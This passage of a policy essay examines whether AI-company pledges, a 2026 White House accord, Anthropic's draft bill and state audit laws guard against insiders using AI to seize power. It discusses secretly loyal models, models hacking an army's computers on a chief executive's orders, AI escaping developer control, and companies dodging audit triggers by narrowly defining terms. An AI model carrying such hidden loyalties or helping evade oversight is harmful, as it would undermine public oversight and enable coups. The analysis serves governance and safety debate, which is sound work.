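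Both decisions make sense if the worry is criminals using the model. Forethought also recommends letting defenders use hacking capabilities first. But each measure leaves a powerful capability with the company and the few people it chooses, so a trigger designed to prevent misuse by outsiders can increase the danger from insiders. To guard against both, the company would also have to let independent people monitor how its leaders used the model.

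A company can also withdraw its promises. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a third version, which introduced safety roadmaps and reports on the risks from its models but dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for this change is that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But the pledge lapsed before anyone could rely on it in a close race, when the company would have the most to lose by pausing. Forethought argues more generally that company policies are easier than laws both to adopt and to remove.

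The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed in September 2026, also relies on promises. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the work. Axios summed up these terms as "police yourselves" in Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement creates no common auditor or testing method.

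The board committee could make a coup by a chief executive harder if its members were really independent. But the accord's wording is about keeping models under their makers' control. In the text that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces, companies promise that their technology will behave "as intended" and will not hack other systems "in unintended ways". These promises don't rule out a secretly loyal model, or one that hacks an army's computers on the chief executive's orders, because both behave as the person directing them intended.

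Anthropic's draft bill has a clearer trigger but covers other dangers. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, a judge could block a model only if it threatened to cause more than $1 billion in damage or to kill or severely injure more than 50 people. The threat would also have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon, or a model that escaped its developer's control. A coup in which robots surrounded parliament and nobody fired a shot might meet none of these conditions. A coup that began with a large cyberattack could meet them, but only when the coup was about to happen.

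Illinois will require outside audits of AI developers starting in 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March of that year, so the first audits may come after the best time to look for a secret loyalty. Auditors who only check whether a company follows its own safety plan also won't look for dangers the plan leaves out.

A revised version of the FRONTIER Act may come closest to what is missing. According to a report cited by Lau and colleagues, it would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI that helps build new models with little human involvement. Legislators may be thinking mainly of AI that escapes human control, but at the same stage of development a chief executive could build a secret loyalty into a model without relying on engineers who might object. The bill had not passed by the beginning of December 2026.

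None of these triggers is aimed at insiders who seize power, though some of the audits could help. A trigger for that purpose might depend on how much of a company's research AI does. For example, once AI led a quarter of the research, outside auditors would get access to the training data, and two separate human teams would have to approve each large training run. By Anthropic's figures, the share of its research led by Claude rose from almost nothing to just over a quarter in six months. At that rate, a company that waited until the trigger to recruit auditors could be far past it before they started work.

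A company could also avoid an audit by defining "led" more narrowly, so outsiders would have to measure the share, or the trigger would have to be something harder to disguise, such as the computing power that AI systems use for research. For governments, the trigger could be an order for more than a certain number of autonomous weapons, and parliament would have to approve the rules of command before delivery. A president might still ignore that requirement, but he would have to do so before he had the weapons, while human soldiers could still refuse to help him.
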